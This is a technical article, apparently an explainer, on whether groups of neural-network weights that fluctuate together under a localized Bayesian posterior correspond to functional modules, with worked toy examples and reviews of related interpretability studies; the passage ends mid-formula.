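# Finding functional modules in neural networks from the posterior covariance of their weights

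## Background: trained networks, posteriors and modules

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, without anyone deciding what each weight will do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One way is to add random noise to all the weights of the trained network at once, favour the disturbances that leave it performing about as well as before, and record which weights moved together. The question is whether those weights do the same job.

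Finding modules from the posterior covariance of the weights would be useful because many methods for finding a network's functional parts start from a behaviour that someone has already chosen. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a large family of these methods, in which the researcher assembles prompts that exercise one ability, such as comparing two numbers, and looks for the smallest set of parts that reproduces it. Estimating the posterior covariance requires only a network and a dataset, so this approach could in principle find parts that no one had thought to look for.

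### Weights, loss and circuits

The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly a network does when its full list of weights is w. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training lowers L and stops at some weights w*.

Most language models are transformers. Each token position in a transformer has a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately. Barez and colleagues explain that the stream at any depth equals the original token's vector plus everything added since, so researchers can study the parts one by one. A component is a named part of the network together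 with its weights, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identified computation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the best-known example, the induction circuit, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The circuit continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding token to every position, so the position that holds B also holds information about A. In the second layer, an induction head at the later A compares the current token with this copied information, finds a match at B's position, and copies B into the prediction. If there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the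 text and contributes almost nothing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer cannot do this because B and the later A start out with no information in common.

There is direct evidence for this account. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a replication. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealized one and compared the change in loss with the change from ablating the head (removing its output). For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching recovered about 65%, and extending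 the rule to match pairs of tokens added another 10%, for a total of about 75%.

Researchers already know the structure of the induction circuit, so it makes a good test case for methods meant to discover structure. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model of the same kind, with two layers of eight heads and about 3 million weights. They counted a pair of tokens uv as an induction pattern only if it occurs twice in the text and v follows u no more than 5% of the time in general, which excludes common word pairs.

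### The localized posterior

To shake a network in a controlled way one needs a probability distribution over weight settings. The usual choice is the localized posterior, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, wrote down as

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where L is the average loss on n training examples and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the trained weights.

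The first term penalizes loss, and the inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly. (Many papers use "inverse temperature" for β alone.) If two weight settings are equally far from w* and one has a loss higher by 1/(nβ), its probability density is lower than the other's by a factor of e, about 2.7. At nβ = 1,000, a loss increase of 0.001 lowers the density by this factor, so the samples stay close to the trained network's performance. At nβ = 10, the same drop in density requires a loss increase of 0.1, so the samples include networks that perform markedly worse.

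The second term pulls the weights back toward their trained values, and the localization strength γ controls how strongly. The term matters most along directions in which L does not change, where the weights spread out as a Gaussian with variance 1/γ. If γ were zero, the weights could drift to a quite different network. Lau and colleagues introduced the term as a soft substitute for a small ball around w*, because confining a sampler to a hard-edged ball is difficult.

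The word "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training data, so setting β = 1 and replacing the pull toward w* with an ordinary prior gives back Bayes' theorem. The localized version describes the neighbourhood of one trained network, rather than all the networks that might have fitted the data. Nobody can compute it exactly at realistic sizes, so researchers draw approximate samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps.

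### Covariance, curvature and flat directions

The covariance of two weights over a set of samples is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The weight covariance is the matrix of covariances for every pair of weights. For a model with 3 million weights, it has 9 trillion entries, and most published experiments instead correlate a smaller set of observables, which are numbers computed from the weights, such as the loss on one example. A covariance between two losses is different evidence from a covariance between two weights, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

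Two weights covary because of the shape of the loss around w*. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes that shape to second order. Consider a toy network with two weights and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², trained to w₁ = w₂ = 1. Every entry of its Hessian is 2. The curvature is 4 when both weights rise equally and zero when one rises and the other falls by the same small amount. The second change is a flat direction, a combined change of weights that leaves the loss almost unchanged, and it exists because the loss depends only on the product of the weights. The localized posterior spreads out along this direction, and at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100 the quadratic approximation gives the two weights a correlation of about −0.95.

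The toy model also shows where the Hessian no longer describes the loss well. The loss stays at exactly zero only along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Along the straight line, it rises as the fourth power of the distance, which the Hessian doesn't include because it contains only second derivatives.

A flat loss also does not guarantee that the computation stays the same. Unless the network is already optimal, two settings of the weights can have the same average loss but compute different functions, with one better on some inputs and worse on others. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* and propose instead measuring how far the outputs move from those of the original network.

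Like the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix F describes the effect of small weight changes, but on the model's predictions rather than on the loss. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. F is also a covariance matrix of gradients, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains, but that covariance is taken over data with the weights fixed, whereas the weight covariance is taken over samples of the weights. The Hessian and F are equal when the model's predictions match the true distribution of the data, a relation that *TLXML* (2025) derives for the kind of loss used above. Real networks don't match it perfectly, so each matrix only approximates the other.

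### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues call a statistical model regular if different weights always give different predictions and F is positive definite everywhere, meaning that every small change of weights shows up in the predictions to second order. They call any other model singular. Neural networks are singular because many weight settings compute the same function.

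Some of this freedom comes from the architecture. In an attention head, the matrix W_V reads information in and the matrix W_O writes it out, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that only the product W_O W_V affects the output. Multiplying W_O on the right by any invertible matrix and W_V on the left by its inverse leaves this product unchanged. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, that alone gives 64² = 4,096 free directions. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, Murfet gives the example of a ReLU neuron, which passes positive inputs through and blocks negative ones. Its incoming weights can be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down with no effect. He finds these symmetries, which exist whatever the network has learned, rather boring. He is more interested in the freedoms that differ from one solution to another and reflect how each solution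 models the data.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover such models. Its central quantity near a trained network is the local learning coefficient λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ, so a low coefficient means that this volume shrinks slowly. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂² the coefficient is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴ it is ¼, and halving ε removes only about 16% of the volume. If the loss is locally a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, which is also half the rank of the Hessian, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this match fails for more complicated shapes. In practice, researchers estimate λ as nβ times the average rise in loss under the localized posterior. Murfet trusts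 changes in these estimates during training more than their absolute values, since nobody knows the true value for a language model. Because λ is a single number for the whole neighbourhood, it measures the amount of freedom but doesn't identify which weights share it. Identifying them requires looking at covariances.

### Three senses of "module"

A module in a neural network can be defined in at least three ways. A structural module is a group of units with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of weights or components that serve one function and depend little on the others. A third candidate definition is a group of weights that fluctuate together under the localized posterior. Most people who look for modules care about the functional kind, and the question here is whether these fluctuations reveal it.

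That should not be taken for granted, because the more obvious approach of inferring function from wiring has already failed in some cases. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two densely wired groups of 25 neurons. Each group received the image of one handwritten digit, and the task required the groups to exchange, ideally, a single bit indicating whether the other digit was odd or even. The experimenters varied the share of possible connections between the groups and measured how much each group specialized in its own digit. They did this by reading digits out of each group's activity, by ablating one group, and by correlating activity with each digit. By all three measures, specialization was weak even when fewer than about 11% of the possible cross-connections were present, which counts as very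 modular on the standard structural score. It rose sharply only when the groups were almost cut off from each other. Although these are toy networks, they show that highly modular wiring does not guarantee functional specialization.

For fluctuation, the clearest demonstration with a known answer comes from physics. Elliott and Murfet simulated the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site of a grid holds a spin that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. They put a wall of dead sites down the middle of a 20 × 20 grid, left one gap, and picked one spin in the left half. From 20,000 samples at each temperature, they computed the covariance of that spin with the total spin of each half, which is a covariance of observables in the terms above. At a moderate inverse temperature of around 0.35, the covariance with the spin's own half was more than 25 times the covariance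 with the other half, and the samples alone were enough to tell which side of the wall the spin was on.

A magnet performs no task, however, and the wall is a feature of its wiring. Elliott and Murfet's experiment recovers structural modules from fluctuations, but showing that fluctuations also reveal functional modules requires evidence from networks that perform tasks. The result also depends on the temperature. Near an inverse temperature of 0.44, correlations extend across the whole grid and through the gap, so the ratio between the two covariances drops toward 1 and the wall almost disappears from the data.

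## Why weights in one module might fluctuate together

The wall in Elliott and Murfet's magnet shows up in the covariances because it removes most of the energy terms that involve spins on both sides. The argument for neural networks has the same form, with the loss in place of the energy.

### When the loss splits in two

Suppose a network has two modules, with weights u in the first and v in the second. The argument starts from two premises. First, no weight belongs to both modules. Second, the loss is a sum L(u, v) = L₁(u) + L₂(v), so a change in u costs the same whatever v happens to be. The pull toward the trained weights is a sum of squares, so it splits as well, and the localized posterior becomes

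p(u, v) ∝ exp(−nβL₁(u) − (γ/2)‖u − u*‖²) × exp(−nβL₂(v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²).

This is a distribution over u multiplied by a distribution over v, so u and v are independent. Every weight in u therefore has zero covariance with every weight in v, and any observable computed from u alone has zero covariance with any observable computed from v alone. This holds exactly at every nβ and γ.

So if a weight in u and a weight in v really do covary, the loss is not the sum of one term that depends only on u and another that depends only on v. This does not show that weights with a high covariance share a function, or that weights with none have separate functions, which is what anyone looking for modules wants to conclude.

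The second premise is also more restrictive than it looks. Two modules that matter on different inputs satisfy it, because the loss is an average over examples. If u affects only the predictions on computer code and v only those on French text, each example contributes to L₁ or L₂ but not both. But modules that contribute to the same prediction usually violate it. With squared error, the loss then contains the product of their errors, which averages to zero only if the errors are uncorrelated across the data.

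Zero covariance between two weights is weak evidence that they serve separate functions. Consider a single neuron that computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ and should output x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. Half the mean squared error is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², so a and b are independent under the posterior, even though they work together to compute a single sum. The factorization argument gives a reason for weights in different modules not to covary, but it doesn't guarantee that weights in the same module will.

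Weights can also be uncorrelated without being independent. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the loss w₁²w₂² at its minimum w₁ = w₂ = 0. Either weight can move freely as long as the other stays at zero, but moving both raises the loss, so the zero-loss settings form a cross. Flipping the sign of w₁ changes neither the loss nor the distance from the origin, so the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is exactly zero. A search through raw weight covariances would therefore miss their coupling. But w₁² and w₂² are correlated, at about −0.21 for nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, because when one weight is large the other has to be small.

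### The Gaussian approximation

Near the trained weights there is a simple formula for the covariance. Write w = w* + Δ and suppose that training reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. To second order the loss is L(w*) + ½ΔᵀHΔ, with H the Hessian. Substituting this into the localized posterior gives

p(Δ) ∝ exp( −½ Δᵀ(nβH + γI)Δ ),

where I is the identity matrix. This is a Gaussian centred on w*, and its covariance is

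Cov(w) ≈ (nβH + γI)⁻¹.

Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, the variance is 1/(nβλ + γ). The loss controls the variance in steep directions, and γ alone controls it in flat ones, where λ is zero. If training stopped a little short of a minimum, the leftover gradient shifts the centre of the Gaussian but does not change its covariance. Negative curvature is a bigger problem because the formula then describes a valid distribution only if γ exceeds nβ|λ|.

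The toy network of the previous section, with loss now written as ½(ab − 1)² and trained to a = b = 1, makes a good test. Every entry of its Hessian is 1. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, the matrix nβH + γI has 10,100 on the diagonal and 10,000 off it, and inverting it gives a correlation between a and b of

−nβ/(nβ + γ) = −10,000/10,100 ≈ −0.99.

The two weights move in opposite directions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and in the same direction with a standard deviation of only 0.007. If the experimenter raises γ to 10,000, the correlation becomes −10,000/20,000 = −0.50, even though the network and the data are the same. Someone who grouped weights whenever their correlation exceeded 0.7 in size would group a and b at the first setting but not at the second.

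Making γ very small to avoid this would make the approximation inaccurate. At γ = 1 the formula gives a correlation of −0.9999, but the true correlation on the branch of the curve ab = 1 that passes through the trained weights is only about −0.83, because the samples spread far enough along the curve for its bend to matter. At γ = 100 the formula is within 0.01 of the true value.

### Parts in series and parts in parallel

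The losses ½(ab − 1)² and ½(a + b − 2)² have the same Hessian at a = b = 1, with every entry equal to 1, but their networks are built differently. In the network that computes ab, the weights are in series. The signal passes through a and then b, so setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. In the network that computes a + b, the weights are in parallel and contribute separately to the sum. Setting one to zero removes only half of the output, and each weight can make up for the other.

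Since the Gaussian formula depends on the loss only through H, it gives both pairs the same covariance for every nβ and γ. To this order, a strong correlation between two weights is equally good evidence for a chain of dependent steps and for two interchangeable duplicates. The difference matters for ablation, because ablating one part of a chain should remove the behaviour, whereas ablating one of two duplicates may do little.

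Higher-order statistics can separate the two cases. Along the curve ab = 1, the sum a + b grows as the weights move apart. For example, the sum is 2 when both weights are 1, and 2.5 when they are 2 and ½. So a + b correlates with (a − b)², at roughly 0.6 when nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100. For the parallel pair, this correlation is exactly zero.

Elliott and Murfet work out the general version for observables. If φ and ψ are two observables and H is invertible, then without the localization term

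Cov(φ, ψ) ≈ (1/nβ) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ψ,

with the gradients taken at w*. This leading term again contains only the Hessian. It vanishes if the gradient of φ is zero at w*, as it is when φ is the average loss itself, and the next term brings in the third derivatives of the loss. Those are what distinguish ab from a + b. Elliott and Murfet also show that if the loss were exactly quadratic, the covariance between the average loss and the loss on one example would carry no information, at this order, about which examples depend on which directions. This is one argument for correlating losses, as most published experiments do, instead of raw weights.

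The same formula weights each direction by 1/λ, so the flattest directions dominate. An example's loss has a large covariance with other observables when it changes a lot along directions that barely affect the average loss. In a singular network, some of the λ are zero, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Elliott and Murfet reply that the covariance itself is still well defined and can be estimated by sampling without inverting H, which is an advantage over methods that need the inverse. But in the localized posterior, γ limits the spread along exactly flat directions, so the largest contributions may be the ones that depend most on the experimenter's choice of γ.

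### Two pairs of weights

Adding a second pair of weights to the toy network gives it something to divide into modules. Let

f = ab·x₁ + cd·x₂,

with target x₁ + x₂ and inputs that have mean zero and variance one. Write p = ab − 1 and q = cd − 1 for the errors of the two pairs, and ρ for the correlation between the inputs. Half the mean squared error is

L = ½(p² + q² + 2ρpq).

When ρ = 0, the last term vanishes and the loss splits into one part that depends on a and b and another that depends on c and d. The two pairs are then independent. At the usual setting, a and b have a correlation of −0.99, as do c and d, so any sensible grouping method would recover {a, b} and {c, d}.

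When ρ = 0.8, the loss no longer splits into separate terms for ab and cd. If ab is slightly too large, making cd slightly too small recovers most of the lost accuracy, because x₂ tends to resemble x₁. The two products therefore move in opposite directions. The Gaussian formula gives the following correlations at nβ = 10,000.

| Input correlation ρ | γ | a with b | a with c | ab with cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
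| 0 | 100 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10,000 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | −0.97 | −0.01 | −0.80 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | −0.36 | −0.17 | −0.53 |

In the third row, the products correlate at −0.80, but the raw weights a and c look unrelated. This is because changes in b offset nearly all the movement in a, leaving ab almost unchanged. This private movement has a variance of 1/γ = 0.01 along the flat direction of the first pair, while the movement that the two pairs share has a variance of only about 0.0001. A correlation divides the covariance by the total spread of each variable, so the private movement makes the correlation between a and c close to zero. Computing the products first cancels the private movement and reveals the coupling. Symmetries in real networks create the same kind of private movement among far more weights.

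Raising γ to 10,000 suppresses the private movement, and the raw correlation between a and c strengthens to −0.17. It also restrains the products, whose correlation weakens to −0.53. No setting of γ makes the raw weights as informative as the products. The products were easy to choose here because the network's formula was given.

The two pairs could be counted as one module because each can partly replace the other on this data, but they don't form a circuit, since neither pair uses the other's output. Setting ab to zero would remove the first pair and raise the loss to 0.5, and retraining the second pair to cd = 1.8 would then lower it to 0.18. On a dataset with uncorrelated inputs, the same weights would show no coupling between the pairs, and retraining the second pair would not reduce the loss. The posterior covariance therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network, so two researchers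 who study the same model on different text could reasonably find different candidate modules.

### Coupling through a gap

In the toy example the loss either splits or clearly does not, but modules in a real network are probably weakly connected, like the two halves of Elliott and Murfet's magnet. The wall between the halves had a gap of one site, and the grid wrapped around at its edges. If the wall had been complete and the grid had not wrapped around, the energy would have been a sum of two terms, and the covariance across the wall would have been zero at every temperature. With weak connections, how clearly the wall appears depends on how far correlations reach. Near the critical inverse temperature of about 0.44, they extended through the gap and hid the wall. At inverse temperatures below about 0.2, the spins were nearly independent, so the covariances were small both within each half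 and across the wall.

In the simulation, both covariances collapsed above the critical value. Elliott and Murfet attribute this to the sampler getting stuck among states where nearly all the spins point the same way. The true equilibrium distribution includes both the mostly-up and the mostly-down states, and its covariances are large. They compare the stuck sampler to the localized posterior, which also stays in a single basin of the loss.

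In a second experiment, they closed off the edges of the grid and put a solid wall across its right half. This left an open region A on the left and two regions on the right, B and C, connected only through A. They chose two spins in each region and computed the covariance of each spin with the total spin of every region, using 20,000 samples at an inverse temperature of 0.44. Each spin covaried most with its own region, at about 25 to 41. Spins in B and C had covariances of about 11 to 16 with A and at most about 1 with each other's region. The barrier was therefore clearly visible near the critical temperature, where the wall in the first experiment was barely visible, probably because the second wall had no gap.

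Of the two spins in A, the upper one had a covariance of about 15 with B and 3 with C, while the lower one had 4 with B and 13 with C. Both belong to one region with no wall inside it, but a method that grouped spins by their covariances with B and C would separate them. Grouping weights by their covariances could similarly split a module that serves two others, such as a set of attention heads whose output several later circuits use.

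Elliott and Murfet report a theoretical result about systems that compute something, in this case noisy Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers with some randomness added. Their machine has a controller and two subroutines that handle different classes of symbol. The result concerns a matrix of covariances, with their signs reversed, between the losses restricted to single components and the losses on individual inputs. Its off-diagonal blocks have rank at most two, so at most two independent patterns are needed to describe each block. The subroutines are closer to the functional modules of interest than a wall in a magnet is. But the blocks have low rank rather than being zero, so a method that looked only for missing covariances could fail to find the subroutines.

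### From flat directions to modules

All of this assumes that the loss splits, at least roughly. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why training would produce such a network. They begin with the sources of flat directions.

Researchers have identified three sources of zero curvature in the loss of fully connected networks. First, if the activations in a layer are linearly dependent across the dataset, the next layer's weights can change along that dependence without affecting the loss. Each dependence gives one flat direction per neuron in the next layer. Second, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer also creates directions with zero curvature, although higher-order terms may still make the loss rise along them. Third, if several ReLU neurons are synchronized, meaning they switch on and off on exactly the same inputs, they behave as one linear map,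 so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A group of s synchronized neurons allows up to s² such changes.

For freedoms of the first and third kinds, Bushnaq and colleagues show how to rewrite the network in new variables so that each freedom corresponds to at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers that do not interact. A network with many flat directions therefore has a description with many missing connections, though these may not be visible in the original neurons.

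Modularity enters through the way flat directions combine. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights into θ₁ inside the first module, θ₂ inside the second and θ₁₂ for the connections between them. They use the output-based measure mentioned earlier, which they call the behavioural loss, and write it as

L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + L₁₂(θ₁, θ₂, θ₁₂),

where the last term is zero if the cross-connections are zero. With no cross-connections, moving along a flat direction in one module cannot spoil a flat direction in the other, so the freedoms of the two modules add up. Connected modules can behave like w₁²w₂², which has two flat directions but only a one-dimensional set of zero-loss settings. All else being equal, then, separate modules leave more freedom and give a lower local learning coefficient. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low coefficient, so it should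 also favour modular ones.

The weak point of this argument, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, is that they count the freedoms with θ₁₂ held fixed and don't explain what happens when the cross-connections vary too. Non-modular solutions might also be so much more common than modular ones that the best solution is usually non-modular. They know of no compelling reason to expect this, but they can't rule it out.

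This argument leads to a way of searching for modules. If researchers ignore changes in loss smaller than some tolerance ε, a connection between modules with weight below √ε has no noticeable effect. A stronger connection of weight w removes freedom in proportion to log(w/√ε), at least if the connections act independently. For example, with ε = 0.0001 the cutoff is 0.01, and two connections of weight 0.1 remove as much freedom as one of weight 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose drawing the network as a graph of interacting variables and dividing it into groups so that the sum of these logarithms over all connections between groups is as small as possible.

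This search requires no posterior samples, and the argument behind it concerns the volume of low-loss settings, not the covariance of weights. Both ideas assume that the loss splits. However, a sampler that moves all the weights also moves the cross-connections θ₁₂, even if training left them at zero. If a cross-connection can compensate for errors in both modules, it will covary with weights in each, which can make the modules covary with each other. The covariance between modules is guaranteed to be zero only if the sampler holds the cross-connections fixed or if one corrects for them afterwards, which is the usual reason for using the precision matrix.

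### What later experiments found

Largely the same team ran the first test in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). They rewrote each layer's activations in variables chosen to drop whatever has no effect on later layers and to keep interactions sparse. They estimated the strength of each interaction from gradients, then grouped the variables by applying the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in graphs, to the logarithms of the strengths. Leiden counts connections within and between groups, so this approximated the proposed search with less computation.

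They tried it on small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks usually solve this task with a few waves of different frequencies, and since there is little reason for the frequencies to interact, each should form its own module. In the best of five networks, after some tuning, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. In the others, the modules were less clear. They concluded that the grouping worked sometimes but not reliably, which is discouraging because the right answer for this task is fairly well known.

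The method gave better results on a small image classifier. The interactions it found were sparser than those between principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) in every layer of all five networks, and 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, a single direction was mainly responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. Replacing its value with the average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good causal evidence about what the direction does. On GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the method had no substantial advantage over principal components. The interactions remained dense, and most of the variables had no clear meaning.

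One possible explanation is that a language model uses most of its circuits on only a few inputs. A direction that is flat for nearly every text may be steep for a few, and averaging over the dataset obscures the difference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which cites the work on degeneracy as its direct inspiration, introduces a method that searches for weight directions that can be ablated on some inputs but not others, without requiring anyone to choose those inputs in advance.

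Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply a similar idea to gradients. For each input, they compute how a small change in each weight would move the model's output toward or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then learn a set of weight directions so that a few are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. In a toy network that compresses five features into two hidden dimensions, the five learned directions matched the features almost perfectly. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs on inputs that contained the corresponding feature. The reconstruction still missed 19% of the gradient, which they attribute to interference between features that are active together.

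The method also recovered known circuits in toy models where the circuits share weights. This bears on the first premise of the factorization argument, because if two circuits use the same weights, the individual weights can't be divided into u and v, and a method that assigns each weight to one module will be wrong about some of them. The loss might still split along directions that combine weights, and Chrisman and colleagues look for such directions. But their evidence comes from gradients at the trained weights, and they did not check whether the directions fluctuate independently under a posterior.

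In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) asked whether flat directions line up with individual weights or neurons. They trained student networks of different widths to imitate a fixed teacher network and computed the Hessian of the behavioural loss. They then counted how many of its steepest directions they needed to recover the student's performance. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron, with its 21 weights, required about 10.8 more directions. Once the student was wider, that figure fell to 1.7, so most of the extra weights added only flat directions.

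Three standard pruning methods, which remove single weights or whole neurons without retraining, found little of this freedom. The number of weights they had to keep continued to grow with the student's width. Each steep direction can mix weights from every hidden neuron, and the extra freedom seems to be spread across the network in the same way. On handwritten digits, the number of directions needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network instead of levelling off, so the finding may not carry over to harder tasks.

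The directions are not unique either. Matveev and colleagues note that the ReLU rescaling symmetry changes which directions are steepest. Two copies of a network that produce the same output for every input can therefore have different Hessians and, by the Gaussian formula, different weight covariances.

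## Choosing what to correlate and how to group it

Raw weight covariances depend partly on symmetries that don't affect what a network computes, so researchers usually correlate something else. The table lists four options, with sizes for the transformer that Baker and colleagues studied, which has 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. The sizes are for 10,000 examples and 4 bytes per number. In the table, ℓ_z is the loss on example z, L is the average loss, s_C is any number that summarizes component C, and φ_C is a version of the loss restricted to C, defined below.

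| Quantities | Formula | A group contains | Size of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) | weights | 4.5 trillion distinct pairs, 18 TB |
| One summary number per component | Cov(s_A, s_B) | components | 120 pairs, under 1 KB |
| Losses on individual examples | Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_z′) | examples | 50 million pairs, 200 MB |
| A component's loss and an example's loss | −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_z − L) | components or examples | 160,000 entries, 640 KB |

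### Single weights

Building the 18-terabyte covariance matrix is unnecessary. If the r samples form the rows of a table S, with each weight's mean subtracted, the estimated covariance is SᵀS/(r − 1). For 400 samples, S takes up 4.8 GB, and the 400 × 400 matrix SSᵀ/(r − 1) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full covariance.

The more serious problem is that S contains too little information. Its rows sum to zero, so the estimated covariance has rank at most r − 1. With 400 samples, it describes at most 399 directions out of 3 million and assigns zero variance to every direction perpendicular to those. Also, even if all the weights were independent, about 250 million pairs would by chance have a correlation larger than 0.2 in magnitude across 400 independent samples.

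A low-rank estimate keeps the k directions with the largest variance and adds a separate variance for each weight. With k = 20, this requires storing about 63 million numbers, or 250 MB. But if a network has thousands of exactly flat directions, they all have the same large variance, 1/γ, so which of them the estimate keeps depends largely on sampling noise.

Another approach is to pool the covariances by component. If Σ_AB is the block of covariances between the weights of A and those of B, one pooled measure is

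‖Σ_AB‖² / (‖Σ_AA‖ ‖Σ_BB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It lies between 0 and 1, and it can be calculated from one r × r matrix per component. However, it is badly biased when a component has many more weights than there are samples. Two independent components with 30,000 weights each, all of equal variance, would score about 0.99 with 400 samples. A researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the order of the samples for one component, which destroys any joint movement, and then recomputing the score.

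### Component summaries and example losses

Reducing each component to one number avoids the size problem, but the result depends on which number is used. In the toy network with two pairs of weights, ab and cd, and an input correlation of 0.8, one option is the squared distance of each pair from its trained values. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, the Gaussian formula gives these distances a correlation of only about 0.0001, because nearly all the distance comes from movement that leaves the products unchanged. Another option is the rise in loss when a pair takes its sampled values and the other weights keep their trained ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. The rise in loss is the better summary here, although it doesn't show that the two products move in opposite directions. In a real network, it requires one extra loss evaluation per component for every sample.

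Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, correlate the losses on individual examples instead. They define

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_z′)

and usually divide by the standard deviations to get a correlation. A high value means that the same disturbances of the weights affect both examples. Movement along an exact symmetry changes no loss, so it adds nothing to K.

For an image classifier, Adam and colleagues kept 500 samples from each of 15 sampling runs and recorded each sample's loss on 10,000 images. The resulting 75 million losses take up 300 MB. The calculation took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. With 7,500 samples, the rank of K is at most 7,499, so even this matrix is not fully determined.

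By the factorization argument, examples that use separate modules have zero covariance if the loss splits between those modules, but Adam and colleagues warn that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights. The groups in K are lists of examples, so a researcher still has to find the weights behind a group to turn it into a candidate module, for instance by ablating components and checking which examples the network does worse on.

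### How a posterior average responds to data

The fourth option links examples to components directly. It relies on the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics, which connects how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates when undisturbed.

Suppose a researcher replaces a small fraction h of the data with data from another source, such as computer code. If L′ is the average loss on the new data, the overall loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The posterior average of an observable φ is then

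⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw / ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw,

where π is the localization term. Differentiating the numerator with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL. Differentiating the denominator contributes the product of the two averages with the opposite sign. At h = 0 the result is

d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL).

The susceptibility is this derivative divided by nβ, or −Cov(φ, ΔL).

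A one-weight network with loss ½(w − 1)² gives a quick check. Without localization, w has mean 1 and variance 1/(nβ). Mixing in a fraction h of data whose best weight is 3 moves the mean to 1 + 2h, so the mean changes at a rate of 2 per unit of h. Here ΔL = −2w + 4, so its covariance with w is −2/(nβ), and multiplying by −nβ gives the same rate.

For a single example z, the susceptibility is −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L). Elliott and Murfet show that these values average to zero over the original data, and that averaging them over any new dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset. One set of samples is therefore enough to predict how the posterior average responds to any small change in the data mixture. Retraining the network might change the weights differently.

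### The component observable

To find out how one component responds, Baker and colleagues write the weights as w = (u, v), with v inside component C and u outside it, and use the observable

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*)[L(w) − L(w*)].

The Dirac delta δ restricts the observable to settings where every weight outside C has its trained value. The observable is then the rise in loss caused by moving the weights of C alone. A sampler that moves all the weights never lands exactly on such a setting, so the method uses a separate sampler for each component, which moves only that component's weights v, and one more that moves all the weights.

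Write K_C for the rise in loss in the restricted samples and g_z for ℓ_z − L. Up to a constant that depends only on the component, the estimated susceptibility is

−E_C[K_C g_z] + E_C[K_C] · E_full[g_z],

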